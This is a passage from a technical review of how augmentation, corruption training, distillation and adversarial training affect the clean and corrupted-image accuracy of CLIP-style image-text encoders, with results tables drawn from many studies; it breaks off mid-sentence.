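- Predictions of camera properties also tended to get worse, but by less and not as consistently.
- Matching or mismatched processing had much less influence on the nearest-neighbour classifier.

This is good evidence that augmentation changes what the encoder represents, because the paired models shared their data, architecture and training schedule. The checkpoint result suggests that developers can reduce the traces in an existing model without retraining it from scratch. But Ramos and colleagues added all three alterations together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

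Some of the effect may come from similarity between the training and test alterations. Sharpening exaggerates an image's fine detail by subtracting a blurred copy, so it is nearly the reverse of blurring. Halving an image's size removes fine detail, as blurring does. Training a model to match sharp and blurred images to the same kinds of captions therefore directly encourages it to ignore sharpening and resizing. JPEG compression is less like the training alterations, so the drop in JPEG traces is better evidence of a broader effect.

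Ramos and colleagues didn't measure scores on ImageNet-C, and having fewer processing traces isn't the same as scoring better on it. Even their strongest JPEG compression, at quality 75, was far milder than the mildest in ImageNet-C. Mild compression leaves the object easy to recognise, so an encoder only has to ignore the trace. Under heavy noise or blur, it also has to recognise the object from what little detail remains. An encoder could retain a clear trace of noise and still classify well if the trace doesn't overlap with the differences between class vectors. Measuring between-class variance under noise in the retrained models would show more directly whether augmentation prevents the collapse.

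Training an encoder to ignore these traces might also make it less useful for detecting AI-generated images. Some detectors rely on frozen CLIP encoders, and Ramos and colleagues suspect that these detectors work because the encoders retain the kind of traces that make compression and camera type easy to predict.

Weak augmentation doesn't fully explain the traces. SigLIP doesn't use heavy augmentation either, yet it encodes less information about JPEG compression than other image-text models. Ramos and colleagues say this needs further investigation and that they can't identify the source of the traces with certainty, partly because many developers keep their training data and methods private.

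## What stronger augmentation does to clean zero-shot accuracy

Stronger augmentation can raise or lower accuracy on undamaged images. In the experiments described here, colour changes and mild blur did not measurably lower accuracy and sometimes raised it by about a point. Tight crops lowered accuracy when the model had to match them to the original captions, but raised it when a teacher provided a new target for each crop. Only two of the studies included noise, and none included JPEG compression or simulated weather.

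Most of these studies trained each model only once, so small differences may be random. *MobileCLIP* (Vasu, Pouransari and colleagues, 2023) trained six pairs of models that differed only in the number format of some stored data, which should not affect the scores. The two ImageNet scores in a pair still differed by up to 0.5 points. This is a rough guide to how much scores vary by chance, so smaller differences are best treated as zero.

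### Colour and blur compared with tight crops

Mu and colleagues tested whether SLIP's gains came simply from its augmentation. They trained ordinary CLIP models with a ViT-B/16 for 25 passes over YFCC15M, applying parts of the SimCLR augmentation directly to the captioned images. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, both zero-shot and with a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder:

| Training | Zero-shot | Linear classifier |
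|---|---|---|
| CLIP, crops that keep at least half the image | 37.6% | 66.5% |
| CLIP, colour changes and blur | 38.4% | 68.5% |
| CLIP, tight crops and flips | 36.0% | 66.1% |
| CLIP, all of these alterations | 36.3% | 65.2% |
| SLIP | 42.8% | 72.1% |

The run with colour and blur gained 0.8 points, but it also went back to OpenAI's original square crop, so the gain may not come from colour and blur alone. In the third and fourth rows, which use the same crops and flips, colour and blur added only 0.3 points. Tight crops and flips lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. The crops are the more likely cause, since adding flips in MobileCLIP left ImageNet accuracy unchanged.

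*Attentive Mask CLIP* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) kept the range of crop sizes fixed while adding colour and blur augmentation. Its method, A-CLIP, takes two crops of each image, removes half the patches from each and matches both to the caption. A slow moving-average copy of the encoder selects which patches to keep. The encoder, the data and the number of passes over the data matched those in the SLIP experiment.

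| Losses | Crops only | Crops, colour and blur | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption loss | 41.3% | 42.5% | +1.2 |
| Caption loss and SimCLR | 39.0% | 42.8% | +3.8 |
| Caption loss, SimCLR and BYOL | 41.9% | 43.9% | +2.0 |

(BYOL is a loss that trains the encoder to reproduce the averaged copy's output for the full image.)

The first row is the most useful for corruption augmentation because it has no image-only loss. In the second row, colour and blur mostly recover accuracy lost by adding the SimCLR loss. Adding that loss without them lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 39.0%, probably because the network could match two crops of one photograph by their colours. The extra 3.8 points are therefore little evidence of how photometric augmentation affects the matching of images to captions.

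### Replacing the mild view or adding to it

Strong augmentation helps more when the model also trains on a mildly augmented view of the same image. In the SLIP experiment, zero-shot accuracy was 36.3% when the full set of SimCLR augmentations replaced the mild view. It was 42.8% when SLIP kept the mild view for the caption and applied similar augmentations to two additional views. On a smaller scale, UniCLIP also found that keeping one mild view among three removed the accuracy loss from strong augmentation.

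Removing patches has a similar effect. When Yang and colleagues removed a random half of each image's patches, accuracy fell from 37.6% to 35.0%. Using two such views per image raised it to 38.0% without extra computation in the encoder, since two half-views contain as many patches as one full image.

The largest reported gain comes from Fini, Astolfi and colleagues (2023) in *Improved baselines for vision-language pre-training*. They trained a ResNet-50 for 32 epochs on YFCC15M, matching one mildly augmented and two strongly augmented views of each image to captions. The strong views used SimCLR-style augmentations.

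| Training | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 32.7% |
| SimCLR-style alterations, one view | 35.2% |
| Full recipe with three views | 43.4% |
| Full recipe with stronger, BYOL-style alterations | 43.2% |

Several changes besides the altered views contributed to the 10.7-point gain from the first row to the third. In separate tests, label smoothing (training the model to put slightly less than 100% of the probability on the matching caption) added 2.8 points, separate projection heads for mild and strong views added 2.2, and small edits to the captions added 0.6. Fini and colleagues measured these effects at different stages of development, so the figures can't simply be subtracted from the total, but they suggest that the altered views account for roughly half of the gain.

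The second row seems to conflict with the SLIP experiment. Applying SimCLR augmentation to a single view raised accuracy by 2.5 points in this row but lowered it by 1.3 points in the SLIP experiment, with the same data. A weak baseline probably explains part of the difference. Mu and colleagues reached 34.6% with a ResNet-50 on YFCC15M by adjusting the ordinary training procedure, mainly its mild augmentation. The single-view result is only 0.6 points above that score.

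Fini and colleagues suspect that BYOL-style augmentations are too strong for noisy web captions. A drop of 0.2 points is too small to confirm this, but it does show that going beyond SimCLR's strength brought no benefit.

#### More views also mean more training

Three views per image require three times as many encoder passes, so a fair comparison would train the ordinary model for longer. Yang and colleagues list scores for a ViT-B/16 after different numbers of passes over YFCC15M:

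| Method | 25 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.6% | 39.4% | 42.7% |
| SLIP | 42.8% | 44.1% | 45.0% |
| A-CLIP | 43.9% | 46.3% | 48.0% |

Ordinary CLIP needed 100 passes to reach the score SLIP had after 25. SLIP encodes three copies of each image per pass, or 75 in 25 passes, so much of its advantage could come from encoding more images. The recipe by Fini and colleagues also encoded 75 copies of each image in 25 passes, but with a ViT-B/16 it reached 45.0%, 2.3 points above ordinary CLIP after 100 passes.

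Fini and colleagues also tested whether extra losses between images and captions would help. With the ordinary recipe and a small Vision Transformer, four such losses each raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.0 points. With the improved recipe, all four models scored slightly below plain CLIP's 43.1%. A loss that seems useful with weak augmentation may therefore add nothing once the augmentation is strong. For the same reason, a consistency loss for corrupted images should be compared with a baseline trained on the same corrupted images without the loss.

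#### Classes that depend on colour

Fini and colleagues' recipe, which trains on greyscale and recoloured images, raised the ViT-B/16's accuracy on a dataset of flower species from 53.3% to 58.4%. Flowers are a natural test of whether such training makes an encoder worse at recognising things by their colour. The recipe may avoid this harm because its mild view keeps the original colours.

On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, accuracy fell from 30.2% to 12.6%. But a run with 32 passes instead of 25 scored 23.2%, so results on this dataset vary too much to attribute the drop to the colour changes. The recipe raised average accuracy across 23 datasets from 33.5% to 39.0%.

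### How often the model sees each image

Augmentation should help most when training repeats the same images many times. Without augmentation, the network can memorise an image with its caption, while random alterations make each repetition slightly different. If the network sees each image only once, it has no repeated images to memorise, and altering them may only remove useful information.

Li, Xie and Cubuk (2024), in *Scaling (Down) CLIP*, found this pattern with a ViT-B/32 and subsets of WebLI, Google's collection of web images. They compared no augmentation at all with three options:

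- crops and flips
- RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen edits from a fixed list
- a heavier version that stacks RandAugment operations

All three augmentation options improved zero-shot accuracy when Li and colleagues trained for 30 passes over each of four data subsets. Training on 25 million image-text pairs with the heaviest option gave about the same accuracy as training on 50 million without augmentation. When training made only one pass over the data, augmentation lowered ImageNet accuracy.

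These experiments don't separate the effects of crops and colour changes. The baseline also lacked the mild random cropping used to train most CLIP models, which may explain part of the gain over 30 passes.

Adding views had a different effect from replacing them. Even though no image appeared twice in the single-pass runs, SLIP beat ordinary CLIP when training used fewer than about one billion images. Above that, ordinary CLIP was better. SLIP also needed twice as much computation per image, and at equal total computation it had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the methods compared.

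#### A test of variety at constant strength

MobileCLIP provides a more direct test, because Vasu and colleagues stored a fixed number of altered copies for each image and reused them throughout training. They trained for about 30 passes over 12.8 million images:

| Stored copies per image | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.6% |
| 2 | 63.3% |
| 5 | 64.8% |
| 10 | 64.7% |
| 30 | 64.7% |

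The alterations were equally strong in every row, and only their variety changed. Going from one copy to five added 4.2 points, and further copies added nothing. With five copies, the model trains on each one about six times, so some repetition seems harmless.

The test isn't perfect, because each stored copy had its own teacher outputs, so adding copies also made the targets more varied. Training also added small random changes in brightness, contrast and noise on top of the stored alterations. Still, the result suggests that if a corruption is slow to compute, developers could prepare a handful of damaged copies in advance instead of generating a new one on every pass.

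#### Where repetition falls short as an explanation

On CC3M, a set of about three million captioned images, ordinary CLIP reached its best ImageNet score after 15 of 40 passes and then declined. SLIP kept improving until pass 35, as one would expect if altered views reduce memorisation.

But on YFCC15M, ordinary CLIP was still improving between 50 and 100 passes, so it wasn't yet overfitting at 25, where colour and blur already added 1.2 points in A-CLIP. The augmented methods' advantage also didn't grow steadily with repetition. SLIP's lead over CLIP shrank from 5.2 points after 25 passes to 2.3 after 100, while A-CLIP's rose from 6.3 to 6.9 and then fell to 5.3. Comparing whole methods is only a rough test, but the number of passes can't be the only factor.

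### When the caption no longer fits

Tight crops may hurt because they remove the object that the caption describes. A-CLIP offers a good test because Yang and colleagues chose which half of the patches to remove. Accuracy was 41.3% when they removed the half that the averaged encoder attended to least, and 28.5% when they removed the half it attended to most. Both models trained on half of each image, so the 13-point difference must come from what the missing patches showed.

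With ordinary encoders, choosing which patches to remove gave 40.0%, and removing them at random gave 38.0%. The 41.3% score comes from the averaged encoder, so comparing it with the 38.0% is misleading.

This fits the SLIP experiment. Mild blur and brightness changes leave the main object visible, while a crop that keeps 8% of the picture can easily miss it, so that the caption describes something missing from the encoder's input.

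#### Crops with a teacher

If mismatched captions are the problem, tight crops should stop hurting accuracy once the training target changes with the crop. MobileCLIP trains with such a target. Two large CLIP models act as teachers and receive the same crop as the student, which learns to reproduce their probabilities over the captions in the batch. If a crop leaves out the dog, the teachers assign less probability to the caption about the dog, so the student no longer has to match the crop to that caption.

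Vasu and colleagues varied the augmentation for a ViT-B/16 trained with only this teacher loss on eight million pairs. Some runs added RangeAugment, which changes brightness and contrast and adds Gaussian noise.

| Smallest crop | Other alterations | ImageNet | Average of 38 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the image | RangeAugment for the student | 51.0% | 45.9% |
| 40% | RangeAugment for the student | 55.0% | 48.9% |
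| 8% | RangeAugment for the student | 55.9% | 49.6% |
| 8% | None | 56.4% | 49.1% |
| 8% | RangeAugment for student and teachers | 56.6% | 50.8% |
| 8% | RangeAugment for the student, RandAugment for both | 56.6% | 50.2% |

Allowing tighter crops raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.9 points, whereas in the SLIP experiment tight crops lowered it. Most of the gain came from allowing crops as small as 40% of the image. RandAugment added another 0.7 points, while flips and erasing random rectangles added nothing.

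The fourth row is the most relevant to corruption augmentation. The third row differs from it by adding noise and photometric changes to the student's image only, so the student has to match the output of teachers that saw a cleaner image, as in the teacher losses for degraded images. These additions lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points and raised the average over 38 datasets by 0.5. Both differences are small enough to be random, so the test shows no clear harm or benefit on clean images.

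When the teachers also received the altered image, ImageNet accuracy was 0.2 points higher than without RangeAugment, and the average was 1.7 points higher. Showing teachers the corrupted image may therefore be better for clean accuracy, but it would defeat the purpose of a consistency loss, because the student would learn to copy the teachers' mistakes on corrupted images.

#### Are noisy captions to blame?

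Many web captions fit their images poorly even before either is altered. Fini and colleagues describe YFCC15M as noisier than CC3M and CC12M, a related set of 12 million pairs. Their recipe gained 10.7 points on YFCC15M, 7.9 on CC12M and 6.8 on CC3M. These results give no sign that caption noise makes strong augmentation harmful, since the cleaner datasets should then have gained more. The comparison is rough because the baseline scores come from different studies.

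Label smoothing provides weak support for the opposite view. It trains the model to match each strongly augmented image to its caption with less certainty, which should help if the caption is sometimes wrong, and it added 2.8 points. But Fini and colleagues attribute the gain to less overfitting, since the model's learned temperature also rose.

Bolya and colleagues see an advantage in crops that leave out part of the scene. A caption often mentions several things, but an encoder can match most images to their captions by recognising only the main object. If that object is sometimes missing, the encoder has to use the rest of the caption too. This argument fails when the crop contains nothing the caption mentions.

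### Model size

Larger networks can memorise more, so one might expect them to gain more from augmentation. The available comparisons show no such trend. All of them use YFCC15M and 25 passes:

| Encoder | CLIP | SLIP | Recipe by Fini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 32.7% | 38.3% (+5.6) | 41.5% (+8.8) |
| ViT-B/16 | 37.6% | 42.8% (+5.2) | 45.0% (+7.4) |
| ViT-L/16 | 40.4% | 46.2% (+5.8) | 48.6% (+8.2) |

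Both studies contain an arithmetic error in the gain for the largest model. Mu and colleagues report that SLIP improves the ViT-L by 4.8 points and conclude that the benefit shrinks slightly with size, but their scores differ by 5.8. Fini and colleagues report a gain of 9.5 points in their text, but their table implies 8.2. With the corrected numbers, the gain is about the same at 22 million parameters as at 300 million. These gains come from complete training recipes, so they don't show how model size affects the benefit of colour or blur augmentation alone.

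### Results with hundreds of millions of images

Most of the experiments so far used 15 million pairs or fewer, far fewer than the 400 million used to train the original CLIP. Two studies tested photometric augmentation on larger datasets, and one of them included noise.

#### Noise, brightness and contrast

Mehta, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2022), in *RangeAugment*, developed the method that MobileCLIP later used. It learns how strongly to alter images during training. For each operation $i$, it draws a strength uniformly between two learned limits $a_i$ and $b_i$. An extra loss adjusts these limits so that the altered image has a chosen similarity to the original, measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1, this is

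$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between the two images. A lower PSNR means a stronger alteration. The developer chooses only the target PSNR, and the program finds the limits for brightness, contrast and noise.

With 302 million pairs, RangeAugment raised the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B from 67.1% to 68.3%. A much larger ViT-H scored 77.9% when trained with RangeAugment on 1.1 billion pairs, and 78.0% when trained without it on 2.0 billion pairs. The second comparison changes the data as well as the augmentation, so it could mean that RangeAugment made up for having about half as much data, or that the additional data wouldn't have helped much anyway.

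The ViT-B result is the best direct evidence that training on noise need not reduce clean accuracy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of noise. In a separate experiment on an ImageNet classifier, changing contrast alone added 1.0 point and changing brightness alone added 0.7. Similar gains in CLIP could hide a small loss from noise.

#### Perception Encoder

Bolya and colleagues tested augmentation in 2025 on a ViT-L/14 with 2.3 billion image-text pairs. They added crops that keep as little as 8% of the image, flips, and changes in brightness and saturation. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 points across the ordinary ImageNet validation set and five test sets with natural distribution shifts.

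Much of the average gain of 0.7 points over six datasets came from ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places. Accuracy there rose by 2.4 points, so the other five datasets gained less than 0.4 points on average. The augmentation probably made little difference to accuracy on ordinary photographs.

This result is consistent with the finding that augmentation hurts in a single pass, because the model saw each of its 2.3 billion training images about ten times, for a total of 24 billion images processed. When Bolya and colleagues later trained smaller models to copy their largest one, they made less than one pass over the data and used no augmentation. But they did use augmentation when fine-tuning on 22 million videos for a single pass, and they didn't test either choice.

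The change also came after six others, including a better optimiser and higher image resolution, so its effect might be different in a simpler recipe. Still, the result suggests that a well-tuned model trained on billions of images is unlikely to see the large gains found on YFCC15M.

### How far these results apply to noise, compression and weather

The alterations in these studies are much milder than most of ImageNet-C. The strongest Gaussian blur used by Fini and colleagues has a standard deviation of 2 pixels. It spreads light about as far as a disc with a radius of 4 pixels, since a disc of radius $r$ has a standard deviation of $r/2$ along each axis. Vasu and colleagues lowered RangeAugment's target PSNR from 40 to 20 during training. A PSNR of 20 corresponds to a typical pixel error of 0.1 from noise, brightness and contrast combined.

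| Alteration | Strongest typical setting in these studies | ImageNet-C, severity 1 | ImageNet-C, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, as disc radius | 4 pixels | 3 pixels | 10 pixels |
| Contrast multiplier | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Noise, standard deviation | About 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

The evidence therefore covers blur and noise up to roughly the mildest levels of ImageNet-C, contrast changes milder than that, and no compression or weather effects. Heavier corruption might reduce clean accuracy more, because it can hide the object that the caption describes, as a tight crop does. Adding fog or snow can also make a caption about the weather wrong.

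Corruption augmentation can leave most images unchanged. Fini and colleagues changed the colours of 80% of their strong views, and Mu and colleagues applied tight crops to every captioned image, which lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. If heavy corruption did as much harm per image as those crops, and the harm were proportional to the share of corrupted images, corrupting 5% of them would lower accuracy by less than 0.1 points. None of these studies varied that share, so the estimate depends on an untested assumption. A loss that small would also be too small to distinguish from random differences between training runs.

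## Accuracy on corrupted images after training with corruption

Maharana and colleagues suggest that CLIP may do poorly on corrupted images because pretraining never optimised its image encoder for them. A direct test would be to train two image-text models that differ only in whether their training images include corruption, then score both on clean ImageNet and ImageNet-C. A brief search of preprints found no such test, nor any image-text model trained from scratch with noise, blur, compression or weather effects that has both scores, though one may exist. The nearest experiments either retrain an existing encoder on distorted images or train from scratch on a different kind of damage.

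### A CLIP model trained on noisy images

The study closest in design comes from image generation. *GLIDE* (2021) describes a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step. CLIP can steer this process by computing, at each step, how to change the unfinished picture to better match a text prompt. These unfinished pictures are noisy or blurry, and *GLIDE* suggests that CLIP may guide the process badly because it never trained on such images. The paper therefore trains a base-sized CLIP on noised images of 64 by 64 pixels.

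This noised CLIP guided a generator directly, while the program it was compared with used ordinary CLIP and relied on specially designed extra losses and augmentations. The comparison is between generated pictures, so it doesn't show how accurately the noised model classifies noisy or clean photographs. The noised model also trained on only one kind of corruption, with about a twelfth as many pixels per image as most CLIP models use.

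### Retraining CLIP's encoder on distorted images

The best measurements for a CLIP encoder come from Ravula, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive Representations*. Their frozen teacher and their student both started as CLIP's ResNet-101. If $\tilde u_i$ is the student's embedding of distorted image $i$ and $u_j$ the teacher's embedding of clean image $j$, the loss is

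$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\tilde u_i^\top u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\tilde u_i^\top u_j/\tau}} = -\frac{1}{\tau N}\sum_{i}\tilde u_i^\top u_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j}e^{\tilde u_i^\top u_j/\tau}$$

This is the image-to-caption half of the CLIP loss with clean images in place of captions. In the version on the right, the first term pulls each distorted image towards its own original, and the second pushes it away from all the clean images in the batch, most strongly from those it resembles most.

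Training used ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 130,000 images, for 25 passes. The student therefore processed only about three million distorted images. Ravula and colleagues then froze it and trained a linear classifier on labelled distorted images. For comparison, they took a ResNet-101 already trained on all of ImageNet and fine-tuned the whole network on the same distorted images and labels. Each row of the table has its own student, tested on the distortion it trained on:

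| Distortion | Supervised network | CLIP student | CLIP student, 10% of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pixels removed | 77.5% | 85.9% | 82.2% |
| 75% removed | 75.7% | 84.0% | 80.4% |
| 90% removed | 74.1% | 83.0% | 79.9% |
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 82.2% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.3$ | 75.8% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 71.4% | 76.2% | 73.1% |
| Blur, standard deviation 5 pixels | 76.4% | 83.2% | 80.9% |
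| Blur, standard deviation 9 pixels | 68.9% | 77.8% | 74.8% |

These distortions are severe. Even the milder blur is about as strong as ImageNet-C's heaviest defocus blur. A CLIP encoder can evidently learn to recognise objects in such distorted images after very little training. But these scores are much easier to achieve than the same scores would be in zero-shot classification on ImageNet-C, because there are 100 classes instead of 1,000, the classifier uses labelled examples, and the encoder was trained on the same distortion used in the test.

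The student's lead over the supervised network could come from CLIP's far larger pretraining set as well as from the new loss. A linear classifier trained on unmodified CLIP's embeddings of distorted images would be a better baseline for measuring the effect of the loss alone.

The student models tolerated somewhat stronger distortion than they were trained on. A student trained on noise with $\sigma$ between 0.1 and 0.3 lost accuracy at $\sigma$ between 0.35 and 0.5 but remained more accurate than the supervised network. A change in the type of distortion is harder to handle, and Ravula and colleagues say their method needs some prior knowledge of the type.

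Removing the second term of the loss, the push term, leaves a plain distance loss. This version did worst on images with 90 to 99% of the pixels missing. Collapse can't be the reason, because the teacher was frozen. The push term may help because it concentrates on the clean images that the student is most likely to confuse with the right one, while a distance loss treats errors in every direction alike.

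#### The same idea with a newer encoder

Alexis and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with their three matching terms. Their encoder was DINO, an image-only model, in the form of a ViT-B/16. They fine-tuned the whole student on labelled distorted images after distillation and gave the CLIP student from the earlier method the same final step. Accuracy is again on ImageNet-100:

| Distortion | CLIP student | DINO, fine-tuning only | DINO, distillation then fine-tuning |
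|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of pixels removed | 86.3% | 82.9% | 85.4% |
| 90% removed | 83.9% | 78.3% | 81.9% |
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.3$ | 83.0% | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 77.5% | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Blur, standard deviation 5 pixels | 84.7% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Blur, standard deviation 9 pixels | 78.7% | 80.1% | 83.9% |

The models in the last two columns use the same encoder, images and labels, so comparing them shows the effect of the consistency loss. The loss adds 1.3 to 3.9 points of accuracy, with larger gains under the stronger version of each distortion. Ordinary fine-tuning on distorted images achieves most of the accuracy without the loss.

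The gain was larger when labels were scarce. On STL-10, which has ten classes of photographs and only 5,000 labelled training images, distillation on ImageNet-100 raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.1% under heavy noise and from 69.5% to 91.0% with 90% of pixels removed. This is encouraging for zero-shot classification, which uses no labelled training images, although neither study tested it.

Most of the gain came from matching the summary vector of the whole image, the simplest of the three loss terms. This term alone gave 84.1% accuracy under the heaviest noise and 83.6% under the strongest blur, compared with 84.6% and 83.9% for all three terms. A plain distance loss therefore worked well here, even though it did worst in the earlier ablation. The two studies used different encoders and distortions, and Alexis and colleagues fine-tuned the student afterwards, which could have hidden weaknesses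 in the embedding.

Alexis and colleagues suggest that DINO's features make better targets than CLIP's, but their table doesn't establish this because the difference could come from the architecture. DINO is a Vision Transformer, while the CLIP encoder is an older convolutional network, and DINO beat the CLIP student on noise and blur even without distillation.

Both sets of results are for distorted images. The students received no clean images during distillation, so their accuracy on clean images could be well below the original encoder's. Someone who knows which images are damaged could use a student for those and the original encoder for the rest, but a single encoder for mixed web images would also need training on clean images.

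### Gains without any corruption in training

A model can become more accurate on corrupted images without training on any. In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) made RobustMedCLIP by fine-tuning the image encoder of BioMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on 15 million image-text pairs from biomedical articles. They used 10% of the clean, labelled training images from several kinds of medical scan.

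They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + AB$$

$A$ has 16 columns and $B$ has 16 rows, so correcting a 768 by 768 matrix means learning 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824. Imam and colleagues applied these corrections to the encoder's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image.

Their benchmark, MediMeta-C, adds seven corruptions at five severities, including noise, blur and changes in contrast. They divide every error rate by that of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, so CLIP scores 100 in each column and lower is better:

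| Type of image | Clean error, BioMedCLIP | Clean error, RobustMedCLIP | mCE, BioMedCLIP | mCE, RobustMedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 111.2 | 24.3 | 112.4 | 70.1 |
| Breast scans | 90.1 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 68.2 |
| Chest X-rays | 100.0 | 62.6 | 98.4 | 78.0 |
| Retinal photographs | 364.0 | 95.0 | 372.3 | 134.1 |
| Retinal cross-sections | 104.8 | 42.7 | 103.7 | 69.0 |

Errors fell on both clean and corrupted images, but proportionally more on clean ones in all five rows. RobustMedCLIP made about a quarter as many errors as CLIP on clean blood-cell images, but nearly as many under impulse noise (98.7). Imam and colleagues say their tuning directly counteracts corruption. A simpler explanation is that the model became better at recognising medical images in general, and some of this improvement carried over to corrupted ones.

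Tuning did not always improve accuracy on corrupted images. On a second benchmark, made from low-resolution images, it lowered the clean error on breast scans from 79.2 to 75.5 but raised the mean corruption error (mCE) from 67.6 to 78.7. On corrupted retinal photographs, RobustMedCLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP on both benchmarks, although it did much better than BioMedCLIP on the benchmark in the table.

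Fine-tuning on the right kind of clean images can therefore produce what looks like a gain in robustness, so an experiment that adds corruption during fine-tuning needs a control model fine-tuned on the same images without corruption.

#### Distillation from a larger model

In *CLIP-RD*, Chung, Jang and colleagues (2026) report lower error on ImageNet-C for a small CLIP model, again without corrupting any training images. They trained a ViT-B/16 on about 9.4 million image-caption pairs with a larger CLIP as its teacher. Earlier distillation methods match the student's embeddings and image-caption similarities to the teacher's. CLIP-RD also compares embeddings across the two models, such as the teacher's image embeddings with the student's caption embeddings.

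The student reached 57.2% on clean ImageNet, compared with 55.4% for CLIP-KD, the earlier method it builds on, and 35.5% without a teacher. On ImageNet-C, Chung and colleagues chart the student's mCE divided by CLIP-KD's and find it lower across the corruption categories. (They call this ratio relative mCE, but it doesn't subtract clean error as Hendrycks and Dietterich's measure of that name does.)

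Better clean accuracy alone could produce such a result. CLIP-RD's clean error is 42.8%, or 0.96 times CLIP-KD's 44.6%. If errors on corrupted images fell in the same proportion, the charted ratio would also be about 0.96. Only a ratio clearly below 0.96 would suggest that the new loss makes the student less sensitive to corruption.

### Training on attacks from the start or at the end

A developer could add corruption throughout pretraining or only in a short stage afterwards. The best evidence on this choice comes from adversarial training, which replaces random damage with perturbations computed to mislead the model:

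$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{|\delta_k|\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,t)$$

The inner step searches for the change $\delta$ to image $x$ that most increases the loss for its caption $t$, with no pixel value changing by more than $\epsilon$. The outer step trains the encoder weights $\theta$ on the altered image.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained an image encoder this way from scratch. Their model, Delta-CLIP, is a ViT-H/14, about twice the size of a ViT-L. They trained it on DataComp-1B, an open collection of more than a billion image-text pairs. Finding each perturbation takes several gradient steps, each requiring about as much compute as an ordinary training step. To limit compute, they trained first on 5.12 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels with two attack steps per image, then on 512 million at 224 pixels with three steps, and finally on 128 million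 at 336 pixels with four. They trained the text encoder on clean images beforehand and kept it frozen.

The alternatives, TeCoA and FARE, start from OpenAI's pretrained ViT-L/14 and fine-tune it on adversarially perturbed ImageNet images. TeCoA trains the encoder to match each perturbed image to the text for its correct class. FARE uses no labels and instead adversarially trains the encoder to learn from a frozen teacher, keeping its embedding of the perturbed image close to the original model's embedding of the clean one.

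The table compares accuracy on clean images and under an attack of 4/255 per pixel value. The "other datasets" columns show average accuracy on the nine other classification datasets in *Double Visual Defense*, which cover subjects such as cars, aircraft, flowers, textures and satellite images.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | Other datasets, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
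| OpenAI CLIP | 75.5% | 72.7% | 0%* | 0%* |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.1% | 54.8% | 35.7% | 19.8% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.5% | 64.1% | 17.4% | 13.2% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 74.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% | 23.3% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.8% | 56.6% | 35.4% | 23.8% |
| Delta-CLIP | 74.8% | 73.0% | 60.0% | 56.3% |

*Measured on the version of the same model that takes larger images.

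TeCoA at 2/255 gained 4.6 points on ImageNet but lost 18 points on the nine other datasets. It was trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, so its ImageNet score is no longer zero-shot. On ImageNet-A, whose photographs show ImageNet classes in difficult settings, it fell from 70.8% to 32.5%. Fine-tuning looks nearly harmless when accuracy is measured only on ImageNet. A test of corruption training could likewise miss losses of this size if it measured clean accuracy only on the dataset used for tuning.

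FARE lost much less accuracy than TeCoA. At 4/255, the two were equally accurate on the other datasets under attack, but FARE was almost 9 points more accurate on clean images. This supports using the clean embedding as the fine-tuning target, because it carries more information from the original model than a class label does.

Delta-CLIP did about as well as OpenAI's CLIP on clean images and far better than the other models under attack. Part of the advantage comes from its size and data. Wang and colleagues also used synthetic captions and an extra captioning loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting adversarial training early. A better reference would be a model of the same size trained on the same data without adversarial training. The ViT-H models that Mehta and colleagues trained on one to two billion image-text pairs scored about 78% on ImageNet, so adversarial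 training may have lowered Delta-CLIP's accuracy by a few points, but those models also differ in data and image size.

Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA and FARE overfit to ImageNet because it lacks variety. If so, the data used in the later stage is more of a problem than the stage's late start or short length, and a short stage on varied web images might avoid most of the damage. Ramos and colleagues reduced compression traces in an existing CLIP model by retraining it on captioned photographs, which shows that such a stage can at least change what the encoder represents.

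There is also some evidence that early training makes later training easier. Wang and colleagues connected image encoders to a language model to build LLaVA, a system that answers questions about pictures, and then trained it on attacked images. This improved robustness when the encoder was Delta-CLIP, but training failed completely with ordinary CLIP. Random corruption is less disruptive than attacks, so later corruption training may not need such preparation.

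### Why attacks are only a partial guide to random corruption

Adversarial training and corruption augmentation both teach an encoder to ignore changes in pixel values, but the changes differ greatly in size and direction. Suppose a small change $\delta$ shifts the gap between the correct class's similarity and a rival's by $g^\top\delta$, where $g$ holds the gap's sensitivity to each pixel value. The largest shift an attacker can cause and the typical shift from Gaussian noise are

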